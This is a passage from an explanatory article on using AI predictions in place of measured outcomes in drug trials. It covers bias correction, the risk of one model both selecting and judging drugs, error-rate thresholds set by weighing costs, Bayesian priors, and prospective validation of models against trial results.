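*effect = average predicted change in treated patients without measured outcomes + average of (measured outcome − prediction after treatment) in treated patients with them − average of (measured outcome − prediction) in untreated patients*

The developers must not have trained the model on data from the untreated patients. In the cancer study, the researchers used measured outcomes from half of the patients for this correction. The corrected estimates for both drugs agreed with the conventional ones, including for trastuzumab, where the uncorrected predictions had done worse. The correction used few patients in the later years, with only 40 on anthracyclines and 19 on trastuzumab by year ten.

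Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise, because the correction comes from fewer patients. In the invented trial, 500 measured outcomes per group would leave a margin of error of nearly five points around the four-point difference, too wide to rule out that the drug has no effect. The next table gives the margins of error in the simulation by Dean and colleagues. The weak model is the one that missed four-fifths of the effect.

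| Treated patients with measured outcomes | Measured outcomes alone | Corrected weak model | Corrected near-perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 5,000 | ±0.99 | ±0.70 | ±0.07 |
| 500 of 5,000 | ±0.31 | ±0.22 | ±0.04 |
| 2,500 of 5,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.11 | ±0.03 |
| All 5,000 | ±0.10 | not needed | not needed |

When the true effect is about 0.66, 50 measured patients are too few for the weak model because the margin of error is larger than the effect. With 500 measured patients, the estimate is clearly different from zero.

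The simulations also give a rough rule for how much a model can reduce the number of patients whose outcomes must be measured. When many more patients had predictions but no measured outcomes, the share of measured outcomes still needed for a given precision was close to one minus the model's R-squared. An R-squared of 0.51 cut the number by about half, and one of 0.81 cut it by about four-fifths. Once the predictions are corrected, a more accurate model therefore saves more measurements, even though accuracy was a poor guide to bias before the correction.

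AI predictions usually save few measured outcomes when the event happens to a minority of patients, because even a good model can't predict which patients will have it. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart attack, and a model correctly assigns a 30% risk to a fifth of all patients and a 5% risk to the rest. The risk differs sixfold between the groups, but the model's R-squared is only 0.11, so researchers would still need about nine-tenths as many measured outcomes as they would without it. Very poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the measured outcomes alone would. Dean and colleagues point to a recalibrated version of the method, by Ji, Lei and Zrnic, that avoids this.

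Two conditions matter to a reviewer. The patients with measured outcomes must be a random sample of their group. If they are the people who kept coming back to the clinic, the model's errors for them may differ from its errors for everyone else. The researchers must also wait for the outcomes. If the endpoint is survival at five years, they can't correct the predictions until five years have passed, so the method reduces the number of patients they must follow but doesn't shorten the trial.

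The third condition is a valid comparison group. When Dean and colleagues simulated treated patients who differed from untreated ones in ways the data recorded poorly, the corrected estimates were still too high by up to 0.19, and some of the 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 82% of runs. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a randomised trial also measures outcomes in a random sample of each group, it doesn't need surrogacy either, and its estimate is valid however bad the model is.

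### Unfamiliar patients and drugs

A model used on patients unlike those in its earlier data may make errors that its original validation didn't reveal. Pulaski and colleagues warn that new trial populations, or drugs with mechanisms absent from their four trials, could challenge AIM-NASH, and they rely on pathologists' review and continued monitoring to catch such errors. Review works for a biopsy because a pathologist can look at the slide and disagree with the model, but a doctor can't look at an ECG and check a predicted risk of heart failure five years later.

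A reviewer can ask for a test of whether the new patients resemble the old ones. Dean and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish treated patients' pre-treatment ECGs from those of untreated test patients. It scored 0.557 and 0.517 for the two drugs, where 0.5 is chance, so it could barely tell the two groups apart. A score near 1 would have meant that the heart-failure model was extrapolating. A company should run the same test on ECGs taken after treatment, because the drug may have changed them.

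This test can't detect whether a drug changes the relationship between a measurement and a patient's risk. Patients on a new drug may have ordinary-looking ECGs but a different risk from other patients with similar ECGs. A model trained on heart attack survivors who weren't taking encainide or flecainide might have learned that fewer extra beats mean a lower risk, and repeated the doctors' mistake. To look for such a change, a company can take completed trials of drugs that weren't in the model's training data, apply the model to the early measurements, and compare the predicted effects with the actual ones. Obermeyer and Gossen's test on unseen hERG blockers is a small example.

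The age of the training data is another limitation. To predict outcomes ten years ahead, developers need data from patients measured at least ten years ago, and care may have improved since then. If so, a model could overstate the benefit of a new drug by predicting events that current treatment already prevents.

### When one model picks the drug and judges it

The errors discussed so far arise by accident. They become much more common among successful drugs if a company uses the same model to choose its drugs and to measure their success. A drug can score high because it works or because it triggers the model's errors, and selecting for high scores favors both.

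Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. A model gives high scores to 90 of those 100 and, by mistake, to 99 (1%) of the other 9,900. The company takes all 189 into trials.

| | Drugs that work | Drugs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 9,900 |
| High score from the model | 90 | 99 |
| Succeed in a trial that measures the real outcome | about 81 | about 2 |
| Succeed in a trial that uses the model's score | about 90 | about 99 |

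The third row assumes, as in the earlier example of single trials, that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 2.5% of the time. The fourth row assumes that each drug has the same effect on the score in patients as it did when the company selected it. Under this assumption, more than half of the drugs that succeed are useless.

Random assignment correctly shows that the useless drugs changed the measurements, but it can't fix what the model wrongly infers from that change. A larger trial would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

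Screening more candidates makes the problem worse. If the company screens 100,000 candidates and still only 100 work, the model picks the same 90 good drugs and about 1,000 bad ones. This concern is realistic because the Petrie-Flom Center expects AI to multiply the number of drug candidates. Designing drugs with the model could be worse than screening them, because a program that keeps altering a molecule to raise its predicted score will tend to find molecules that the model scores too highly.

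For now, the overlap is probably more common in early trials than in drug design, since drug design programs mostly predict how molecules bind to a target, not how patients fare. It could occur with AIM-NASH, for example. The EMA qualified the software for phase 2 trials, which companies use to decide which drugs to pursue, and for phase 3 trials. If a drug altered the tissue in a way that the software misread as less scarring, the drug would be more likely to reach phase 3, where the same software would misread the tissue again. The pathologist's review gives some protection, provided the pathologist can change a score by a single stage.

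The FDA's draft guidance on AI doesn't cover drug discovery, so a company could follow all seven steps for its endpoint model without describing how it chose the drug. A reviewer should therefore ask which models and data the company used to design the drug, choose the dose and select patients. If the company used the same model to choose the drug and predict the endpoint, it may have chosen the drug because of the model's errors. Using a different model for the endpoint reduces this risk, but less so if both models were trained on the same records, because they may share errors. Judging the drug with a different kind of measurement, or measuring the real outcome in a random sample of patients in each group, gives much better protection. The sample would expose the errors whether the company used one model or two, because researchers would count actual events, such as heart attacks, instead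 of relying on predictions.

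## Deciding how accurate a model must be

Measured outcomes can show how often a model is wrong, but a regulator still has to decide what error rate to accept. The FDA's risk categories show which models need a strict threshold but don't set a number. A regulator can calculate the threshold from the share of candidate products that work, the harm from each kind of mistake, and the time the skipped test would have taken.

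### From error rates to sound approvals

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate drugs help patients. A model that passes 90% of the drugs that help and 10% of those that don't would pass 270 drugs that help and 70 that don't, so 79% of the drugs it passes would help. A trial that passes 90% of the drugs that help but only 2.5% of those that don't would pass 270 that help and about 18 that don't, so 94% of the drugs it passes would help.

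If a drug has to pass both the model and the trial, 243 good drugs and about two useless ones get through, so 99% of approved drugs work. But the regulator refuses 57 good drugs instead of 30. The 99% figure assumes that the model and the trial make independent errors. This is plausible if the trial counts deaths or strokes, because a useless drug then passes mainly by luck. If the model passes every useless drug that would get through the trial, the figure falls to 93%, and adding the model has not made approvals more reliable.

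The same calculation applies when a company uses the model to choose which drugs to test, but the company can't then count the model's prediction again in place of the trial.

The share of candidate drugs that work matters as much as the model's accuracy in determining how many approvals are correct. The last column of this table gives the highest percentage of ineffective drugs the model could approve if 90% of all the drugs it approved had to work.

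| Candidates that work | Sound approvals, model | Sound approvals, trial | Sound approvals, both | Highest false-positive rate for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 97% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 79% | 94% | 99% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% | 15% |

Which row applies depends on which test the model replaces. The writer Ruxandra Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, as do about 58% of those that reach phase 3. If phase 3 trials have the error rates assumed here, a 58% success rate means that about 63% of the drugs that reach phase 3 work. So the rows near the bottom apply to a model that replaces only the phase 3 trial, and the rows near the top apply to one that replaces all human testing.

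### What each mistake costs

The share of sound approvals ignores the good drugs that a regulator refuses. Statisticians include them by giving each mistake a cost and choosing the error rates that minimise the total:

*expected harm = share useless × false-positive rate × cost of a wrong approval + share that work × miss rate × cost of a refusal*

*Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) shows that several research groups arrived at versions of this rule independently. Its example is a trial for restless legs syndrome with 64 patients in each group. If wrongly approving a drug is three times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the best false-positive rate is 3.6%, with a 15% chance of missing a working drug. By the same formula, the usual 2.5% is best only if a wrong approval is about 4.7 times as bad, assuming the drug is as likely to work as not.

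On this rule alone the trial always beats the model in the first example, because it misses no more good drugs and passes fewer useless ones. The model's advantage is speed. Suppose a good drug would be useful for 20 years before something better replaced it, and the trial takes four of them. Patients lose a fifth of the benefit. The model then does less harm overall than the trial if its false-positive rate is below:

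*2.5% + (good drugs passed ÷ useless candidates) × share of benefit lost to delay × (cost of a refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)*

When 30% of candidates work and the two mistakes are equally serious, the limit is 2.5% + (270 ÷ 700) × 0.2 × 1, or about 10%, so the model in the example just passes. The next table varies the share of candidates that work and how serious each mistake is, again for a model that catches 90% of working drugs.

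| Candidates that work | Mild disease: refusal costs a fifth as much | Equal costs | Deadly disease: refusal costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 10% | 41% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 30% | no limit |

"No limit" means that approving every candidate untested would do less harm than waiting for the trial. Few regulators would accept that, so the result is a good reason to check the inputs. The harm from a wrong approval or a delay also depends on more than severity. If a deadly disease already has an effective treatment, approving a useless drug may do great harm by displacing that treatment. Airlines can keep buying an old aircraft seat while engineers test a new design, so delay does little harm and a simulation has to be nearly as reliable as the crash test.

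### Setting the error rate by disease

Economists have done this calculation with real data on diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the trial size and false-positive rate that together minimise the expected harm to patients, inside and outside the trial. The working version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the costs:

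- *Refusing a good drug* costs each patient the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. Severity is the number of deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.
- *Approving a useless drug* costs each patient 0.07, an estimate of the average burden of side effects from medical treatment.
- *Running the trial* exposes participants to a drug that may be useless. It also delays a good drug, and each extra 1,000 patients per group loses 4% of its benefit.

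The analysis assumes a 50% chance that the drug works. These are some of its results for 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
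| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version gives an ideal false-positive rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% would therefore be too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for some common ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate that conventional trials would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, which is no worse than the mildest of the 25 diseases.

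The principle is sound, but the figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumed share of drug candidates that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume 50%, and report that the figure rises to 51.2% if the share is 60%. Their formulas give roughly 11% if the share is 30% and roughly 4% if it is 10%. Few cancer researchers would expect half of new pancreatic cancer drugs to succeed.

Another objection is that the analysis counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from refusing an effective drug, as if the drug were a cure, although the drug in its trials has only a small effect. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would be a little under 4%, even if half of the candidates worked. If 30% worked, it would be a little over 2%, close to the present standard.

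The single figure for side effects is also crude. Idelalisib and a mild tablet would both get 0.07, though Montazerhodjat and Lo say a company could replace that figure with data from the drug's own early trials. The calculation assumes a fixed supply of drugs. If a regulator approved a quarter of the useless drugs for some disease, companies would have more reason to submit weak candidates, the starting share of effective drugs would fall, and the error rate that had been best would become too lax.

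The 2.5% threshold also assumes how harmful wrongly approving a drug is compared with wrongly rejecting one, but nobody has to state or defend that assumption. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others estimate the harm from each mistake, while FDA officials keep the decision. This would help with models too, because a company would know the estimates before choosing its threshold.

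Investigators choose a trial's false-positive rate in advance, and with random assignment they can rely on it. A model's false-positive rate is unknown until someone checks its predictions against results, and showing that the rate is low takes many such checks. The model's errors may also cluster, so that it makes the same mistake on every drug in a new class.

### Giving a prediction partial weight

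A regulator can use a model and a trial together. Bayesian statistics combine the trial's data with a "prior", a statement of what researchers knew before it began, to give the probability that the treatment works. A model's prediction could be part of the prior. The FDA has had guidance on these methods for medical devices since 2010 but held back on drugs until this year, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains. The new draft guidance for drugs deals mainly with Bayesian methods for the FDA's main evidence on whether a drug works and is safe. It describes the prior as information from before the study, not as a personal belief, a framing that *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports.

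On its own, the restless legs trial has an 81% chance of detecting a drug that lowers symptoms by four points and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that a useless drug works. If a model's prediction of a four-point benefit is given the same weight as 16 extra patients in each group, the chance of success rises, by Grieve's formulas, to 91% for a drug that works as predicted and to 6.9% for a useless one.

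Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model predicts a benefit that isn't there. Suppose it predicts a benefit for one in ten useless drugs and nine in ten working drugs, and predicts no effect for the rest, with the same weight. Averaged over all drugs, the trial's false-positive rate falls to about 2.0% and its chance of detecting a working drug rises to about 89%. Both improve, and the trial still measures real patients. But if the model predicts a benefit for half of useless drugs, the false-positive rate rises to about 4.2%.

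Regulators can lose this advantage by being too rigid. Grieve points out that insisting on a 2.5% false-positive rate, even when the prior favours the drug, forces the trial to ignore the prior. The FDA's draft discusses holding Bayesian trials to the usual rate in some settings. But *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the draft also allows other designs if the company and the agency agree and the company justifies how the design performs across a range of scenarios. Reviewers could use that option to accept a smaller trial alongside a model before they accept a model alone.

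### The case for faster evidence

Long trials delay good drugs and prevent companies from developing some of them. Companies usually patent a drug long before they can sell it, so every year of testing uses up a year of patent protection. The Institute for Progress notes that companies routinely pay more than $100 million for a voucher that shortens the FDA's review by four to six months.

The best evidence on research lost because trials take too long comes from cancer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival. Trials that measure survival take longer when patients live longer. One trial in metastatic prostate cancer took three years, while one in localised prostate cancer took 18. Across 201 combinations of cancer and stage, each ten-percentage-point rise in the five-year survival rate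 was associated with about 9% fewer trials. The number of privately funded trials fell more steeply than the number of publicly funded ones, which suggests that companies avoid slow projects more than society would want.

The FDA has long accepted surrogates for blood cancers, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood and bone marrow, so these cancers can be compared with solid tumours. Surrogates supported 92% of the blood cancer approvals in the sample and 53% of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than solid tumours with similar survival. The two groups had similar numbers of trials where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, so blood cancers don't seem to be simply easier to study.

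The 112% figure is based on a count of trials, and about three-quarters of the trials with a known sponsor were public, but the Institute for Progress and Teslo both describe it as extra private investment. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost reduces it to about 78% or 59% respectively, which is still large. Budish and colleagues estimate that each year cut from development raises research investment by 7% to 23%, and that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because drugs for solid tumours were developed more slowly. They value the loss at $89 billion, with a confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

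The strongest reason to count these losses is that they are invisible. CAST could count the patients whom encainide and flecainide killed, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a company had developed a drug. Budish and colleagues stress, however, that their estimates depend on the surrogates being valid. The PI3K inhibitors were also blood cancer drugs, and the surrogate results did not reveal possible harm to survival. A fast but unreliable model could attract investment to the wrong drugs.

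### Would better drugs make trials quick?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to discover drugs faster than regulators can process them. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that many of these drugs will be clearly safe and effective. "Maybe we don't need all this superstructure," he said of a system built for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects. According to Teslo, who wrote a reply, Amodei also speculated that trials might take one year.

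Amodei in effect argues that the starting share of candidates that work will rise. If it were 90%, a regulator could approve every candidate untested and be right 90% of the time, and a trial would raise this to 99.7%. The trial would still be useful, but it would prevent far fewer mistakes per year of delay.

Teslo accepts that AI will probably design better drugs but thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Investigators still have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to take its course. In osteoporosis, her example, a rat model predicts drug effects so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development because trials that count fractures are so long and expensive. She adds that AI can't reach near-certainty without far more human data, which come from trials. She recommends better surrogate endpoints and quicker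 approval of small early trials, as in Australia, where an ethics committee reviews most of them and the regulator is only notified.

A drug's quality affects the speed of its trial more than Teslo suggests, though she is right about slow diseases. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. In Grieve's example, a drug that lowers symptoms by four points needs 63 patients per group, and one that lowers them by eight points needs 16. Much better drugs could therefore make one-year trials common where the outcome appears within weeks or months. They can't make a fracture or a death happen sooner, so long-term endpoints are the hardest to give up and the most tempting to predict.

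### The case for keeping trials

The osteoporosis figures also support keeping trials, because a drug that prevents fractures can still be unsafe. If 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, and they have the error rates assumed earlier, about 93% of the drugs prevent fractures. A regulator might conclude from this that the trials are nearly redundant, but odanacatib would have counted among the 93%, and its maker abandoned it because of strokes.

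A threshold for predicting effectiveness can't protect patients from harms like this. If one in 20 drugs that work as predicted also has a serious side effect that the model doesn't cover, no more than 95% of approvals can be sound, even if the model always predicts effectiveness correctly. Unexpected harm should therefore count among the consequences of a wrong approval. Trials miss rare harms too, so this argument doesn't justify every large trial.

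Cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints typically stay on the market, and insurers keep paying for them, even when later studies fail to show longer survival, according to the Institute for Progress. If a regulator expects to correct a wrong approval quickly, its calculation will therefore understate the harm.

Regulators can reduce the harm from a wrong approval by withdrawing the drug sooner. If a useless drug does harm in proportion to its time on the market, removing it after two years instead of ten would cut the harm to a fifth, which is the same as moving one column to the right in the table of costs. With 30% of candidates working, a model for a mild disease could then have a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 4%. A regulator that can't reliably withdraw products should use the stricter figure.

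## Testing predictions before the trial results are known

A regulator that has set a limit on wrong approvals must still check whether a model stays within it. The quick way is retrospective validation, or backtesting, in which developers run the model on finished trials and compare its predictions with the known results. Backtests usually make a model look better than it is. Prospective validation means fixing the model and recording its predictions before the results exist, then scoring all of them.

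### Why backtests flatter models

Results can leak into the data that a model receives. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four AI language models which of 675 phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion and which had stopped early. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the four, scored 0.92 with each trial's full registry record. But the record includes the number of patients enrolled, which for a stopped trial is the number enrolled before it stopped. Ranking the trials by that number divided by the planned enrolment scores 0.76 without any AI. Planned enrolment alone, the only one of the two figures available when a trial begins, scores 0.46.

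Without the enrolment figure, Claude still scored 0.90, partly because its training data included many of the trials. When Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrolment from the records, Claude still gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials. Testing on recent trials didn't avoid this problem, since Claude could identify 66% of those whose results had appeared since the start of 2025.

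GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.84 to 0.65 and Claude's from 0.90 to 0.72 on 136 trials that the registry listed as finished only after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because these trials differed somewhat from the others. Claude's training data ran later, and among the 136 trials it scored 0.68 on those it could have seen and 0.82 on the 43 it couldn't, though only nine of those 43 had stopped. Whether a trial stops is also easier to check than a drug's effect, but less useful to a regulator, because poor efficacy or futility was the listed reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the full dataset.

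Researchers also choose which trials to test a method on. RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded Harvard project, used American insurance records to try to reproduce the results of 32 trials. These records show the drugs patients collected and the illnesses that followed. As Wang and Schneeweiss explain in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, the team picked trials whose patients, drugs and outcomes the records could capture. It matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered its plan for each study before analysing outcomes. The correlation between the effects in the trials and in the records was 0.82.

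For the 16 trials whose design the records could reproduce closely, the correlation was 0.93, and for the other 16 it was 0.53. The team divided the trials this way after the fact, so 0.93 may overstate how well the records would predict the next trial. Removing one or two outlying trials could move the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86.

For an approval, the more important question is how often the records show a benefit that the trial doesn't. The project's published results allow a count for 30 of the 32 trials; the other two gave inconsistent results across databases.

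| | Records show a significant benefit | Records don't |
|---|---|---|
| Trial showed a significant benefit (16) | 11 | 5 |
| Trial didn't (14) | 8 | 6 |

A regulator that approved drugs whenever the records showed a significant benefit would have passed 8 of the 14 drugs that didn't beat their comparators in their trials. This overstates the error rate, because some of the 14 may be slightly better than their comparators and the databases were often large enough to detect small differences, but the rate is still far above 2.5%. The project counted seven of the eight as full or partial agreement, mostly because the trials were designed to show that a drug was no worse than another, and a drug that looks better also meets that test.

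A developer who knows the right answer can also adjust a method until it gives that answer. In FLAURA, a lung cancer trial, the hazard ratio was 0.80. Three analyses of patient records gave 0.78, 0.97 and 2.93, according to the slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). Anyone who knew the trial's result would be tempted to prefer the 0.78. To guard against this, the team checked the quality of the data and the matching before comparing outcomes between the groups.

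Most researchers take fewer precautions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons between a trial and an observational study designed to reproduce it. Every observational study came after its trial was published, and only 35% of the papers had a public protocol. Even so, the correlation between the trial and observational results was only 0.58. The paper also cites an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial. Those studies made treatments look much better at preventing deaths than the trials later did, but they also copied the trials' designs less carefully, which may explain some of the difference.

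TRIALSCOPE, a system from Microsoft Research, uses language models to extract patients' histories from medical records and then simulates a trial with them. Schneider (2025) reports in *TRIALSCOPE* that the system simulated 11 published lung cancer trials and matched the hazard ratio, within statistical equivalence, for all nine that had one. This is encouraging, but a system that failed on a quarter of trials would still match all nine about once in 13 attempts. Issa Dahabreh and colleagues objected in an editorial that the simulations did too little to account for differences between patients that the records don't capture. The developers describe the system in *TRIALSCOPE* (2023) as a way to speed up the work of clinical and statistical experts.

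### A prospective test in five steps

A regulator can prevent most of these problems by running the test in a fixed order.

1. *Freeze the model.* The developer deposits a copy with its inputs, prompts and settings, so that someone else can rerun it. A product name isn't enough. When Fezzi repeated an experiment within days, Google had put a newer model behind the same name, and its score rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Another model, DeepSeek, switched between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of a sample of trials when Fezzi asked the same question six times. The developer should therefore also fix how many times to run the model and how to combine the answers.
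2. *Lodge the predictions with a third party.* A registry or regulator dates and stores each prediction before anyone forecasting has seen results by treatment group. A public protocol shows what researchers planned to do, but not when they obtained their answer. The third party should keep the predictions sealed until the trial reports, because a public forecast of failure could drive patients out of the trial.
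3. *Cover every eligible trial.* A rule written in advance selects the trials, for example every phase 3 trial in a given disease that is due to report next year. If the developer skips one, it counts as a miss.
4. *Fix the scoring rule.* The rule states what counts as passing a drug, how large an error in the predicted effect is acceptable, and which simple forecast the model has to beat. In Fezzi's test, DeepSeek ranked trials better than chance, but it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them, and its probabilities were less accurate than giving every trial the same one. It would pass under one rule and fail under another. Statisticians are still proposing new rules for the 32 RCT-DUPLICATE trials, such as the "sceptical p-value" in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*.
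5. *Publish the misses.* The third party releases every prediction with its result, including those for trials that ended early.

The last step matters because successful forecasts attract publicity. In September 2026, for instance, Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) reported that a model had predicted a drug's success before the results of a large trial were public. One correct forecast means little unless readers know how many others the same developer made.

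### Predictions recorded in advance

The best-documented attempt concerns CAROLINA, a trial of two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride. It tested whether linagliptin caused no more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than glimepiride, and the upper confidence limit of the hazard ratio could be no higher than 1.3. While the trial was still running, the RCT-DUPLICATE team registered a plan to predict its result from insurance records. The team matched patients on more than 120 characteristics, then tested the method on two outcomes with known answers. As expected, patients taking linagliptin had far less severe low blood sugar than those taking glimepiride (hazard ratio 0.42) and a similar rate of kidney failure (1.08). The team analysed the main outcome only after these checks, and predicted a hazard ratio of 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.05.

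The investigators presented their results in June 2019, after following patients for a median of 6.3 years, according to ADA Meeting News' *CAROLINA trial finds no difference in CV risk between linagliptin, glimepiride*. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14). The prediction led to the right conclusion, but a guess of no difference, a hazard ratio of 1, would have been closer to the trial's result.

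By April 2026 the team had predicted the results of seven ongoing trials, and results were available for six. The ratios in the table are hazard ratios or near equivalents.

| Trial | Comparison | Predicted ratio | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Linagliptin and glimepiride, cardiovascular events | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| GRADE | Diabetes drugs, blood sugar control | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) |
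| SEPRA | Semaglutide and other diabetes treatment, blood sugar control | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) |
| SOUL | Oral semaglutide and placebo, cardiovascular events | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |
| PRONOUNCE | Two prostate cancer drugs, cardiovascular events | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |
| COBRRA-VTE | Apixaban and rivaroxaban, bleeding | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) |

Four of the six predictions fell within the trial's confidence interval. This test was lenient for PRONOUNCE, which ended early and had an interval so wide that almost any prediction would have fallen inside it. A stricter test compares the predictions with always guessing a ratio of 1. On the logarithmic scale, the predictions were off by 0.15 on average and the constant guess by 0.27, so the records contained information about the drugs' effects. The team had classed COBRRA-VTE as a trial it could reproduce closely, but its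 prediction greatly underestimated the difference between the drugs.

These forecasts required records of patients who had taken both treatments, so every drug was already on sale. The method can help a regulator decide whether to approve a new use for an existing drug, but it can't predict the effect of a drug that nobody outside a trial has taken.

AI forecasts for unapproved drugs are newer, and few are on record. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, simulates trials with virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters forecasts for several high-profile trials before the results were known, and five out of six proved correct, according to *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026). One forecast was for del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Novartis's chief executive expected the drug to earn up to $5 billion a year. BioinvestGPT predicted an insignificant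 benefit, and in September the trial missed its goal.

Giving the forecasts to a news agency was a simple form of depositing them with a third party. But six trials are too few to show much. If phase 3 drugs succeed at the usual rate of 58%, someone who predicted success every time would get at least five out of six right about one time in five.

In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform for larger tests, which would run four forecasting challenges a year. Its software searches the web for the earliest mention of each trial's outcome and excludes trials whose results were already public, which they say is surprisingly hard to determine. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses language models to predict the results of experiments from their registrations, and finds the forecasts accurate enough to be useful for decisions.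 When the study checked whether the models recalled the results, they recalled none for the 39 papers in the main set, but they did for some papers it had excluded because their results were already public.

### How hurricane forecasters do it

The US National Hurricane Center runs a prospective test every year. It issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre works out the path each storm took, measures how far off every forecast was, and publishes the average errors alongside those of the computer models it consults. It also compares them with the errors of a basic statistical model that uses little more than past storms and the current storm's recent movement, and considers forecasts skilful only if their errors are smaller.

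The centre has used AI models since June 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Forecasters could score the model and its competitors on the same storms, so they didn't have to rely on DeepMind's backtests.

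Drug regulators could copy this procedure, but they shouldn't expect the same accuracy. A hurricane model predicts what a storm will do when nobody interferes with it, and it learns from decades of storms governed by the same physics. To predict a treatment effect, a model has to compare what happens to patients with and without the drug, but each patient experiences only one of the two.

The closest equivalent in meteorology would be predicting what happens to a storm after people try to weaken it. The US government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide in Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983. Winds dropped by 10% to 30% on four of the eight days of seeding, but researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken in the same way on their own. Today's models could estimate much better what a seeded storm would have done without seeding, just as a good prognostic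 model might replace a control group. But their accuracy on unseeded storms wouldn't show how well they predict the effects of a new seeding method.

Hurricane forecasters also learn quickly because they can check each forecast within five days and make hundreds in a season. A trial that counts heart attacks may take five years to test one prediction.

### How many predictions are enough

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a model passes fewer than 2.5% of ineffective products, which is the error rate of one conventional trial. If the model's true error rate were exactly 2.5%, it would judge each ineffective product correctly with probability 0.975, and the chance that it judged *n* of them correctly in a row would be 0.975 multiplied by itself *n* times. The regulator needs a run so long that such a model would complete it less than 5% of the time:

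*0.975ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.975 = 118.3*

To show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly approves fewer than 2.5% of ineffective products, regulators would need to see it judge 119 such products before their trial results are known, without a mistake. Two trials that each have a 2.5% error rate would both pass a useless drug only 0.0625% of the time (0.025 × 0.025), and showing that a model's error rate is below that would take about 4,800 products. If the model makes mistakes, it needs a longer record.

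| Error rate to rule out | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 2.5% (one trial) | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 0.0625% (two trials) | about 4,800 | about 7,600 | about 10,100 |

The 10% row is there because the earlier cost calculation sometimes allowed a limit that high.

The time this takes depends on how many drugs fail. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and if 58% of phase 3 drugs succeed, about 36 a year fail. A model that forecast all of them could complete a run of 29 in a year and a run of 119 in a little over three. A run of 4,800 would take more than 130 years, so nobody can show from a track record alone that a model is as reliable as two trials.

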